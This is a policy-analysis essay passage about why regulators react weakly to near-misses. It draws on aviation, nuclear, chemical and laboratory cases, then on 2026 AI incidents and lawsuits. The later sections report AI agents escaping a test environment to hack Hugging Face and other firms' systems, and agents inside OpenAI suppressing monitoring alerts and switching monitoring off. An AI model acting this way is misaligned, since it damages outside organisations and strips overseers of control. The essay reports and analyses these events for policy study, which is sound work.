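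Both descriptions are accurate. Suppose two officials have each read only one of them and have to decide whether to require a second filter, which would cost each company $200,000 a year. Both know that the existing filter is down for one minute in every hundred, and they expect one mistaken command a year. The first official has read the company's statement, which leaves out what the command would have destroyed, and imagines a loss of $5 million. The second has read about the other company and estimates the loss at $50 million.

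| | Read the company's statement | Read the critic's description |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the filter is down | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Loss if it is | $5 million | $50 million |
| Expected loss per year | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Cost of a second filter per year | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Decision | Leave the rules alone | Require a second filter |

The officials agree on the odds but reach opposite decisions. Dillon thinks near-misses usually affect people this way, by changing how bad the consequences seem rather than how likely they seem. Expert testimony that the filter fails 1 percent of the time would change neither official's mind, and the first would need to hear about the four days without prescriptions.

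An AI company will usually be the first to describe its own near-miss. After a disaster, victims and journalists can describe what happened, but the only record of a blocked command may be in the company's own logs. The company also has an incentive to say that its filter worked, because that reassures customers and investors.

Developers do sometimes describe an incident in alarming terms, as OpenAI did when it presented the Hugging Face hack as evidence of how capable its models were. But that hack was impressive as well as dangerous. An agent that confuses a live database with an old copy looks incompetent, and its developer gains nothing by dwelling on how much it nearly destroyed. The public may therefore hear franker accounts of near-misses that show off a model's abilities than of those that show its mistakes.

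A bland description can also mislead the company. In a study of in-flight anomalies on uncrewed NASA missions between 1989 and 2010, reported by the engineering magazine Design World, NASA was more likely to recognise an anomaly as a near-miss when its leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the project's significance. If an AI company's managers mainly reward speed, its engineers may file the blocked command as routine, and then there will be no public description at all.

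### An experiment on support for regulation

None of these experiments measured support for regulating AI after a near-miss, or compared it with support among people who had read about actual harm. Hidalgo and colleagues asked people to judge the morality of particular acts, and the hurricane studies measured how people would protect themselves. Supporting a rule is a different decision, because other people may bear most of the burden and supporters have to trust the government to enforce it.

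Researchers could test this with the two prescription companies. Participants would read a short news story in which either an AI agent or a human administrator looks after the company's database. The story would have one of four versions:

- There is no incident.
- The agent or administrator sends the command to erase the database, the filter stops it, and the story stresses that the filter held.
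- The same thing happens, but the story stresses how close the company came to losing everything.
- The filter is down, and the company loses its database.

Two possible culprits and four versions would make eight groups. Everyone who reads about an incident should learn that the database was live, that the filter is down 1 percent of the time, and that losing the records means four days without prescriptions. Otherwise people might think the near-miss was less dangerous rather than just luckier, as in the story about the driver and the leaves. The second and third groups should get the same facts, so that any difference between them comes from the emphasis.

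Participants would then say whether the government should investigate the company, fine it, make all such companies report near-misses, or require a second filter. Each rule should come with a cost, such as 50 cents on every prescription, because people readily support precautions that seem free. The survey would also ask how likely a serious accident is, how worried people feel, and how they would divide the blame among the agent or administrator, the company and the developer. Half the participants should answer the policy questions first and half last, in case people adjust their view of the risk to justify the penalty they have just chosen.

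People also differ in how they tend to interpret near-misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* presents a ten-question scale for this tendency, shortened from 21 questions after testing on 298 people. Including the scale would show whether the story's emphasis changes most people's minds, or only those of people already inclined to see near-misses as warnings.

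If support for regulation was much higher after the loss than after either near-miss, that would confirm that people discount near-misses. Comparing the near-misses with the no-incident version would show whether a scare increases support at all. If people who read that the filter held wanted less regulation than people who read about no incident, the companies' descriptions would be reducing support for regulation. If the gap between the loss and the near-misses was wider for the AI agent than for the human administrator, Hidalgo and colleagues' claim about machines and outcomes would extend to policy.

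The last comparison needs the most participants. Researchers need about 400 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations between them. They need about 800 in each group to detect that one gap is wider than another by the same amount, because both gaps are uncertain. Eight groups of 800 make 6,400 people, which is more than Hidalgo and colleagues recruited for their whole book and about twelve times as many as Stuart and Kneer had.

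Even a survey of that size can't show how many people would notice a near-miss, though polls taken after real incidents can help estimate this. The researchers should also give the survey to legislative staff and agency officials, who are more likely than the public to hear about a near-miss and who decide whether to act on it.

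## When near-misses changed the rules in other industries, and when they did not

Aviation, nuclear power, chemical storage and laboratory research have cases with clear records of what the warning was, how much harm it did, whether and how the authorities responded, and how long they took.

### Close passes over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided half a mile from Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was following Route 4, a published path along the east bank of the Potomac River that ran beneath the approach to one of the runways. In *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, calculated that a helicopter over the bank at 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a plane on the normal descent.

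Controllers at the airport had known about the danger for more than a decade. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in May 2013, controllers formed a working group and proposed moving that stretch of Route 4 east, over a highway. Members later told investigators that they knew of no formal reply, though one recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government. Years later the group asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs the control tower, to mark the spot as a "hotspot" on its helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used that term only for places on the ground. It did accept boundary changes the group had proposed in response to noise complaints.

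Airlines made 944,179 takeoffs and landings at Reagan National Airport between October 2021 and December 2024. On 15,214 occasions, an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Most of these were probably not near-misses, because controllers often let pilots keep apart by eye, though the radar data don't show which pilots could see the other aircraft. On 85 occasions, about two a month, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, and these are harder to dismiss.

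The FAA had radar records of close passes but did not use them to track the problem until after the crash. Individual reports were easy to lose among thousands of others. Pilots filed 16,116 safety reports about the airport in under five years, including 85 about close calls with helicopters. Controllers filed 172,518 reports in eleven years, including 90 about such close calls. The Army battalion that flew the route had no reports about hazards there. In the year before the crash, its brigade's safety manager received five near-miss reports from the battalion, three of them about collisions with wildlife.

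One standard safety measure made Reagan look safer than average, but it left out encounters at low altitude. Pilots near the airport received automated collision-avoidance instructions to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 times nationally. Collision-avoidance systems suppress those instructions when a plane descends below 900 feet, and the helicopters on Route 4 flew much lower than that.

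The FAA restricted helicopter flights immediately after the fatal collision, and 44 days later it removed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from its charts. According to the US Department of Transportation, it also stopped letting pilots keep their aircraft apart by sight within five nautical miles of the airport. An FAA rule (2026) made the helicopter restrictions permanent. The route was already dangerous in 2013 and the FAA had the power to change it then, but after a near-collision that harmed no one, the agency left it in place for almost twelve years.

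Congress moved much more slowly, even after 67 people had died. The NTSB had argued since 2008 that planes should carry equipment to receive the position signals that other aircraft broadcast. Congress told the FAA in 2012 to start writing such a requirement, then repealed the instruction in 2018. After the collision, the Senate unanimously passed a bill to require the equipment. In February 2026, the House voted 264 to 133 for it, one vote short of the two-thirds needed under fast-track rules, The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported. AVweb's *House Passes ALERT Act* (2026) reports that the House later passed a rival bill by 396 votes to 10. Negotiators from both chambers agreed in principle on 17 November, almost 22 months after the crash, but according to Walsh's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (2026), they still had to settle the rules for military aircraft. A legislature that takes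 two years to respond to an AI near-miss may therefore be no slower than one responding to a disaster.

### The 737 MAX, before and between its crashes

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX made the plane's software repeatedly push its nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew, who switched off the motor that was moving the tail and landed safely in Jakarta. The crew reported only some of what had gone wrong. Mechanics worked on the plane overnight, and the next morning it took off with a different crew, suffered the same fault and crashed into the sea, killing 189 people.

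These two flights are about as close as real life comes to the two prescription companies. The same plane flew both times with the same fault, and an extra pilot on the first flight may have made the difference. The near-miss drew almost no response, but the officials who could have grounded the MAX did not hear about it before the second flight took off, so nobody had time to discount it.

Nine days after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. China grounded the planes the next day, and the United States followed two days after that.

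The 189 deaths in the Lion Air crash were not enough to ground the MAX. Boeing's defenders could point to the airline's maintenance and pilots, which became much harder after a different airline lost a plane in a similar way. The FAA also believed the new instructions would protect passengers until the software was ready. A temporary fix can reassure a regulator after a disaster just as it can after a near-miss.

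### Scares that did lead to rules

In May 2026, a tank of methyl methacrylate, a flammable chemical used to make plastics, began to overheat at the GKN Aerospace factory in Garden Grove, California. Crews spent days cooling it while tens of thousands of people stayed away from their homes. The tank didn't explode, and no injuries had been reported by the time officials lifted the evacuation orders, according to ABC7 (2026). Residents had already filed a class action against GKN.

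CalMatters (2026) reported that California's strictest rules for preventing chemical accidents did not cover methyl methacrylate. Within weeks, State Senator Tom Umberg, whose district includes Garden Grove, rewrote an existing bill to close the gap. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 27 September, four months after the emergency. The law requires inspections at least every three years (Umberg, *Governor Newsom Signs Senator Umberg’s Chemical Safety Legislation Following Garden Grove Emergency*). New storage sites that pose an explosion risk must have backup cooling and can't be next to homes. Umberg said that Californians "cannot rely on good fortune" for their safety, which is close to the philosophers' case for ignoring outcome luck.

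Umberg's first proposal would have set stronger standards for more kinds of explosive chemicals, but legislators cut it back in last-minute talks, according to Reyes-Velarde (2026) in *New law tightens rules on explosive chemicals after Garden Grove scare*. The law's limits on where companies can build apply only to new sites, so they don't affect the GKN factory, which was preparing to reopen when Newsom signed the law.

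Even so, California did more in four months than the federal government did after a much worse event. In April 2013, ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, and killed 15 people. The Environmental Protection Agency took until January 2017 to tighten its accident-prevention rules, and the new rules still didn't cover ammonium nitrate. The comparison is loose, because a state can often legislate faster than a federal agency can write a rule, but it shows that deaths do not always produce a stronger response than a scare.

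The fastest response came after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 over Oregon on 5 January 2024. The plane had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that hold the panel in place. Nobody was sitting in the two seats beside the hole, and the injuries were minor. The FAA grounded 171 similar planes the next day. On 24 January, it barred Boeing from increasing production of the MAX until the company improved its quality control.

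The FAA might have been gentler if another manufacturer's plane had lost a panel. Boeing's earlier MAX crashes had killed 346 people, and the FAA had faced years of criticism for grounding the planes too late. Officials were probably responding to those deaths as well as to the missing bolts. Similarly, in May 2025, three months after the collision near Reagan National Airport, a military helicopter and an airliner came too close to each other near the airport. The NTSB investigated this near-miss and published its early findings, according to Fox 5 DC's *New NTSB report reveals details of near-miss at Reagan National Airport*. A disaster can make officials take the next near-miss seriously.

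No such disaster had occurred at an American commercial nuclear plant before Three Mile Island. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Pennsylvania plant, operators misread what was happening and part of the reactor core melted. The plant released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days before the accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped licensing new reactors for about a year, and in August 1980 it issued new rules on emergency planning. The accident was a near-miss for the public, but the plant's owners lost a reactor and faced a clean-up that cost about $1 billion.

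The Three Mile Island accident also followed a near-miss. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators made a similar mistake. The Ohio reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and an operator closed a backup valve in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could damage the core. The company had still not sent new instructions to the other plants when the valve stuck at Three Mile Island.

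The pathogen research case began in June 2014, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that it might have exposed about 75 of its staff to live anthrax. In July, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government laboratory near Washington, and the CDC admitted that it had shipped a flu sample contaminated with a deadly strain. Nobody fell ill. In October, the White House cited such lapses when it paused new federal funding for experiments that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause lasted until December 2017.

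None of the three lapses involved an experiment of that kind. But critics had been calling for limits on such research since 2011, when two research teams made a deadly bird flu spread between ferrets, so they had a proposal ready when the lapses made laboratory safety a political issue. An AI near-miss could likewise lead to a rule about a different danger from the one it revealed. If an agent nearly deletes a prescription database while Congress is debating a bill on AI-made weapons, the near-miss might help the weapons bill pass without prompting any action on the filter.

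### What separated the two groups

| Warning | Harm it did | Main official response | Time until that response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collision at Reagan, 2013 | None | FAA removed the route, after 67 deaths | Almost 12 years |
| First 737 MAX crash, 2018 | 189 deaths | FAA grounded the fleet, after 157 more deaths | 4½ months |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Wrecked reactor, no immediate deaths | New emergency-planning rules | 17 months |
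| Laboratory lapses, 2014 | No illness | Pause on some research funding | 4 months |
| Boeing door plug, 2024 | Minor injuries | Grounding, then a limit on production | 1 day, then 19 days |
| Garden Grove, 2026 | No reported injuries, mass evacuation | New state law | 4 months |

The amount of harm doesn't reliably predict which of these events led to new restrictions. The fleet kept flying after the first MAX crash, the deadliest warning in the table, while four events that killed nobody at the time led to new restrictions.

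Near-misses draw a stronger regulatory response when they are visible and disruptive. The passengers on a plane that passed 200 feet above a helicopter probably never knew about it, but the tank in Garden Grove led to the evacuation of about 50,000 people, according to Umberg's office, and each of them had a reason to complain to a legislator. A hole in the side of an airliner is also easy to film. The laboratory lapses disrupted fewer lives, but people already feared anthrax and smallpox. For AI, this suggests that a blocked command in a company's logs will move officials less than a precautionary shutdown that closes pharmacies for a day, even if the blocked command was more dangerous.

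However, disruption is also a harm, since evacuees lose wages and sleep. Garden Grove, Three Mile Island and the door plug all did a small harm and could have done a large one, so they may show only that governments respond to modest harm. The purest near-misses in these histories were the 2013 near-collision, the first Lion Air flight and Davis-Besse, in which nothing happened that an outsider would notice, and none of them led to a rule in time.

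A single dramatic event also seems to get more attention than many small ones. Each close pass at Reagan National Airport that ended safely made the arrangement look more reliable, and the NTSB describes how keeping aircraft apart by eye gradually came to seem normal. But the controllers' first proposal followed a single event, so this can't be the whole explanation.

An older incident at the same airport is a better comparison. In the 1980s, controllers cleared a Boeing 727 and a helicopter to take off at about the same time on crossing paths. The 727's captain braked, and the plane stopped on the grass about 130 feet from the river. Nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. This near-miss led the NTSB to recommend that the FAA publish a chart of helicopter routes. The first edition of that chart, which later included Route 4, came out in February 1986.

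The FAA was responsible for the airspace both times, but a published recommendation is much harder to ignore than a subordinate's request. In the 1980s, the FAA received a public recommendation from an independent investigator. After 2013, the warning came from its own controllers, who took their proposal to their manager. The NTSB could find no written record of the requests or of any reply.

It also matters whether there is a clear culprit. GKN owned the tank and Boeing had built the plane, so officials could act against a company. At Reagan, the FAA had drawn the route itself and would have had to find fault with its own work. After the first MAX crash, the possible culprits included the airline, the pilots, Boeing and the FAA, which had approved the design. An AI near-miss could easily look more like that crash than like Garden Grove, since several companies may be able to blame one another.

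Officials who already had the power to act could move faster, but they did not always use it. The FAA could ground the door-plug planes in a day without anyone's permission, and the White House could pause research because it controlled the funding. But the FAA also had the power to ground the MAX after the first crash and to move Route 4 after 2013, and it did neither. California's legislature had to pass a law, which is normally slow, but it did so in four months.

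Having a proposal ready made a similar difference. Umberg had a bill he could amend, and the critics of virus research knew what they wanted to stop. The controllers at Reagan also had a proposal, but it led to no change for almost twelve years. Once people had died, the FAA could remove the route in weeks, partly because it was obvious which route to remove.

### Must the conditions be in place beforehand?

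The political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy changes when a recognised problem, a workable solution and favourable politics come together. Some writers on AI governance have turned this into a list of conditions that countries must meet before a crisis for it to produce an international agreement: a trusted institution with technical expertise, a cause that nobody can dispute, harm shared by several countries, aligned political interests and a ready solution.

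Chernobyl is the best example of new rules following quickly when an institution was ready to draft them. The 1986 explosion spread radioactive material across Europe, and within five months governments had adopted two treaties, one on warning other countries of nuclear accidents and one on helping countries respond to them. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and had the experts and lawyers to draft both. Three Mile Island, which harmed nobody abroad, produced no treaty. But Chernobyl was a catastrophe, so comparing the two accidents can't separate the effect of preparation from the effect of harm.

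For national rules, the claim is partly right. Preparation helps explain how fast officials acted and what they did, but it is a weaker explanation of whether they acted at all. In one respect, Reagan met the conditions better than Garden Grove did, because the people who understood the danger had written the solution years in advance. But nobody outside the FAA was demanding that solution.

The claim is also hard to test. Five conditions, each present or absent, make 32 combinations, and six cases can cover at most six of them. Someone who already knows the outcomes can usually find a condition that was missing in the cases where the rules did not change. "Favourable politics" is especially hard to judge separately from the outcome, since a law's passage is often the main evidence for it. It would be fairer to score the conditions for an AI near-miss in its first week, before anyone knew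 what the government would do.

Drafting a rule in advance is still sensible, because it takes little effort compared with what is lost by missing the few months when officials are willing to listen. But a near-miss may not be enough to get an AI rule adopted. The controllers at Reagan had a good proposal and a near-miss to support it, and their proposal was not adopted.

### The near-misses nobody hears about

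These cases are a misleading sample because all of them are famous or at least well documented. A near-miss usually becomes known because it was dramatic enough for people to notice at the time, like the door plug, or because a disaster followed and investigators looked for earlier warnings, as they did at Reagan. A dull near-miss with no later disaster probably stays in a filing system.

Suppose an industry has 1,000 serious near-misses and 20 of them become famous. Ten of the famous ones lead to new rules, and so do ten of the other 980. Someone who studies only the famous cases will conclude that near-misses lead to new rules half the time, when the true figure is 2 percent. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how often near-misses lead to new rules from the four successes out of six in the table above.

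The bias also makes ignoring a near-miss look more dangerous than it usually is. Davis-Besse and the first Lion Air flight are known because serious accidents followed them. Many other ignored warnings were never followed by an accident, so officials who ignore one are not usually proved wrong, which helps explain why sensible people keep ignoring them.

Some safety improvements prompted by near-misses also go uncounted. The NTSB found that one helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had set off collision alarms in airliners near Reagan National Airport. No law followed, and nobody can know whether the change prevented a crash. Counting only official rules may therefore understate how often near-misses make an industry safer, even though focusing on famous cases overstates how often they lead governments to act.

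The fatal collision in Washington revealed some hidden problems. Afterwards, the FAA audited its helicopter charts nationwide and scheduled updates for areas including Los Angeles, New York, Chicago and Houston. The charts had needed attention before the crash, but a historian looking for ignored warnings in 2024 would have had little reason to check them.

A better study would begin with a complete list of near-misses and track what happened after each one. Aviation comes closest to having such a list, in an FAA database of 8,781 reports of near midair collisions from January 1987 to March 2021. Thirty of them occurred near Reagan National Airport, and the FAA rated three of those critical. Researchers could draw a random sample of the reports and check what officials did within two years of each event, then do the same for actual collisions that involved similar mistakes. The sample would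 have to end in 2021, when the FAA changed its software and stopped adding new reports to the public database.

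## What authorities did about the AI incidents of 2026

AI has no counterpart to the FAA's list of near midair collisions, but there was a group of similar incidents in 2026, in which models from four developers got into outside organisations' computers during tests. That year, American states were also suing one of those developers, OpenAI, over deaths and other harms that they blamed on its chatbot. The responses to the test incidents and to the alleged harms are easier to compare than the responses to a chemical tank and an aircraft, because the company, the country and some of the officials are the same.

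### What the intrusions damaged

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had got into some of the computers that run its service. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own models, which had left a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated and counted about 700 agents that had attacked Hugging Face.

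The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by Hugging Face's services. The company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. Tampering was the greatest danger, because developers around the world download these files and altered copies could have spread the damage to them. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that the company found no unauthorised software in what it shipped and no bulk copying of its databases. He warns that these findings cover only the logs and machines that investigators examined, so they do not prove that nothing else left the company.

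Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July, that its model Claude had got into the systems of three outside organisations on three occasions, according to CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*. By September, it had disclosed a fourth incident. Anthropic said the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had got into three companies.

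The intrusions were real, and the organisations that suffered them had to investigate and repair their systems. But no injuries were reported, and the known damage was small compared with what the same abilities could have done to a hospital or a power company.

The Hugging Face hack became public because its victim, Hugging Face, detected the break-in and announced it before OpenAI said anything publicly about its own part. Almost two weeks later, when Fortune (2026) reviewed what was known, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report and OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original announcement. If a safeguard had stopped the models from leaving the test environment, no outsider would have noticed anything, and officials would have depended on OpenAI to tell them. The harm may therefore have mattered more because it alerted officials than because it gave them a reason to punish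 OpenAI.

### The official response

Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they told the company to preserve its records, protect employees who report dangerous conduct, and stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe. The demand to stop testing would have made just as much sense if the models had never reached Hugging Face. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, went further and issued a subpoena. He wanted to know whether OpenAI's safety controls and oversight had broken consumer-protection law, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.

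In early September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry and asked OpenAI for internal communications and technical details by 1 October (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He accused the company of withholding important details from its own report on the hack and of giving outside investigators too little information. He also asked what would happen if AI agents broke into banks, utilities or other critical infrastructure, and who would be liable. None of that had happened in the hack, so he was responding to the harm a later incident might cause.

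But Hawley had another reason to act besides the hack, which was by then seven weeks old. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned with a public warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and Hawley cited such warnings in his letter. Without them, the inquiry might have come later or not at all.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the hack. The disclosures therefore did not prompt the investigation, though they may have changed what the FTC was looking for. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by two broadcasters,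 notes that neither described the specific conduct under examination.

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also distrusted the companies' warnings. Walker reports that Ferguson thought AI firms were trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would keep smaller competitors out. An official who believes this may discount an alarming disclosure even if he doesn't discount near-misses in general.

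The White House relied on a pledge by leading AI companies to police their own development of AI, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September. Trump compared the pledge to a constitution, but according to Walker, its rules resembled what the companies were already doing.

| Date in 2026 | What officials did | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | House members unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models | Nothing unless it becomes law |
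| August | Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI | Nothing by itself |
| August | Alabama served a subpoena on OpenAI | Information |
| By September | California announced a formal investigation | Nothing by itself |
| 8 or 9 September | Hawley opened his Senate inquiry | Answers requested by 1 October |
| 28 September | Florida asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI | Nothing unless a judge grants it |
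| 29 September | The White House obtained the companies' pledge | Voluntary steps |
| 30 September | The FTC confirmed its earlier investigation | Possible demands for documents and testimony |
| About 30 September | California served a subpoena on OpenAI | Information |
| 16 November | California sued OpenAI | Nothing unless a court orders it |

Only the two subpoenas compelled OpenAI to do anything, and they required it only to provide information. The letter from the fifteen states had some indirect force, because a company that destroys records after such a warning can expect trouble if a case reaches court. The other entries are requests, promises, or proposals that need a judge or a legislature to take effect.

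Florida's request shows how near-misses can be used in a dispute that began over something else. The state had been suing OpenAI over its chatbot since June when Axios revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of possible incidents. Walker notes that Florida's attorney general cited that article when he asked for the injunction. Most of those incidents probably did little damage, and no prosecutor would have sued over one of them alone. But together they could help persuade a judge that OpenAI's safety measures were inadequate.

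### California's lawsuit

California had the longest official involvement with the hack. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, first announced a formal investigation, then served the subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) confirms the suit and accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public.

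Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes two main arguments in the lawsuit. The first is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, which in American law means an unreasonable interference with something the whole public has a right to, such as safety or clean water. Bonta says OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. The second argument is that OpenAI deceived people when it made promises about safety and security.

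Both arguments fit a case in which almost nobody has suffered a loss. Suppose the first prescription company had told pharmacies that three independent safeguards protected their records, when it had only one filter. An attorney general could accuse it of deception even though the filter held and no pharmacy lost any data. But in a deception suit, the company would be liable for the false promise rather than the dangerous practice. If it had promised nothing, or had warned the pharmacies that it had only one filter, the danger would have been the same but the deception claim would have failed.

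Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Like the Model Penal Code's fines based on what an offender gained, those remedies depend less than compensation does on whether the conduct happened to cause harm.

The hack is also only part of the case. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, quotes Bonta as saying it was "only one of 80 known incidents". In early October, OpenAI had reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta used both disclosures against the company. Disabling a monitor inside a company hurts nobody outside it, so this evidence is closer to a pure near-miss than the hack is. Prosecutors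 had the evidence because OpenAI published it, and other developers may remember that when they decide what to disclose.

California calls the hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). People tend to say this about anything that has already happened, as the experiments on the drowned boy and the flooded farm showed. The state's argument would be much stronger if it could produce warnings that OpenAI received before July. Evidence from October and November can show that OpenAI had a continuing problem, but not what it should have foreseen in the summer.

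The experiments had also suggested that people might blame a rogue program for a harmless AI failure and excuse the company. Bonta rejected that excuse, telling reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." His view is weak evidence of the public's, since a prosecutor needs a defendant and cannot sue a program. But he was willing to hold OpenAI responsible even though nobody there had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

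OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He added that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. He has a point about being singled out, because the letter from the fifteen states, both subpoenas, Hawley's inquiry and California's suit all concerned OpenAI, although Anthropic, Meta and Google had also disclosed intrusions.

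None of the intrusions is known to have injured anyone, so the amount of damage doesn't easily explain why OpenAI got most of the attention. OpenAI's intrusion was the first to become public, and its models had escaped from a test environment, whereas Anthropic's models had used an internet connection that the company left open by mistake. An escape sounds more alarming than a configuration error, whatever the models did next. Bonta's figure of 80 incidents suggests that he also saw a pattern at OpenAI, though nobody has published a comparable count for all four companies.

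Private lawyers moved faster than California. On 29 September, a public-interest law group sued OpenAI over the hack, calling the company's conduct an unfair business practice that "threatens serious harm on the public". This suit, too, was therefore about possible future harm. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had praised OpenAI's help in investigating and repairing the damage.

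### The response to alleged harm from chatbots

By September 2025, a teenage boy's parents had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided their son to suicide. Attorneys General Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware met the company's lawyers and sent a joint letter about the growing number of reports of harm to children. "I am absolutely horrified," one of them said, according to The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. Later that month, Bonta talked to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Bonta told a reporter that he was "encouraged" by the talk and by what the company had done since the lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

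On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over its chatbot. The state accuses the company of selling ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The complaint's ten counts include claims for deceptive practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance and strict liability (PPC Land, 2026). Strict liability can make a company pay for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. Florida is seeking civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each violation.

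Florida is also seeking damages, restitution, the surrender of profits, a court order to change OpenAI's conduct, and a declaration that the company's distribution of ChatGPT in the state is a public nuisance, according to State AG Report. The state wants Altman to be personally liable, and the Florida Attorney General's complaint accuses him of "utter disregard for the risk to human life". The state's evidence includes chat logs connected with a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The logs are also part of a criminal investigation.

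By the time California sued over the hack, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over its chatbot. Boone reports that the states allege the chatbot has hurt children, given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia, and coached people to hurt or kill themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Courts have not yet decided most of these claims. It will be hard to prove that the chatbot caused the harm, because a person who dies by suicide after talking to a chatbot may have had many other troubles.

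In one private suit, a woman identified only as Doe says that ChatGPT fed a stalker's delusions and helped him plan violence before police arrested him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that she is suing for negligence, defective design, failure to warn and unfair competition. She argues that the danger will grow again once the man regains access to the chatbot. Someone who has already been harmed can therefore use that harm to bring a future risk before a court, which is harder for someone who narrowly escaped.

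New laws also followed alleged chatbot harms. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, over the death of her 14-year-old son. A California senator introduced a bill on companion chatbots three months later, and Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025. The law, Senate Bill 243, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. It also lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000.

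| | Hugging Face hack | Alleged chatbot harms |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | One company's data and credentials exposed | Suicides, violence, delusions, dangerous medical advice |
| First lawsuit by a state | 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure | More than eight months after the parents' suit |
| States suing by mid-November 2026 | One | At least eight |
| Main claims | Public nuisance and deception | In Florida, those plus negligence, strict liability and fraud |
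| Remedies sought | Changed practices, surrender of profits | In Florida, those plus damages, restitution and civil penalties |
| Legislation | Bills | Bills and at least one state law |

### Why the hack led to a faster lawsuit

The first state lawsuit over a teenager's death took at least twice as long to arrive as the first over a break-in, the opposite of what we would expect if officials simply responded more strongly to greater harm. Bonta responded to an alleged death in September 2025 by writing a letter and speaking well of OpenAI's response, but he sued over a hack that injured nobody.

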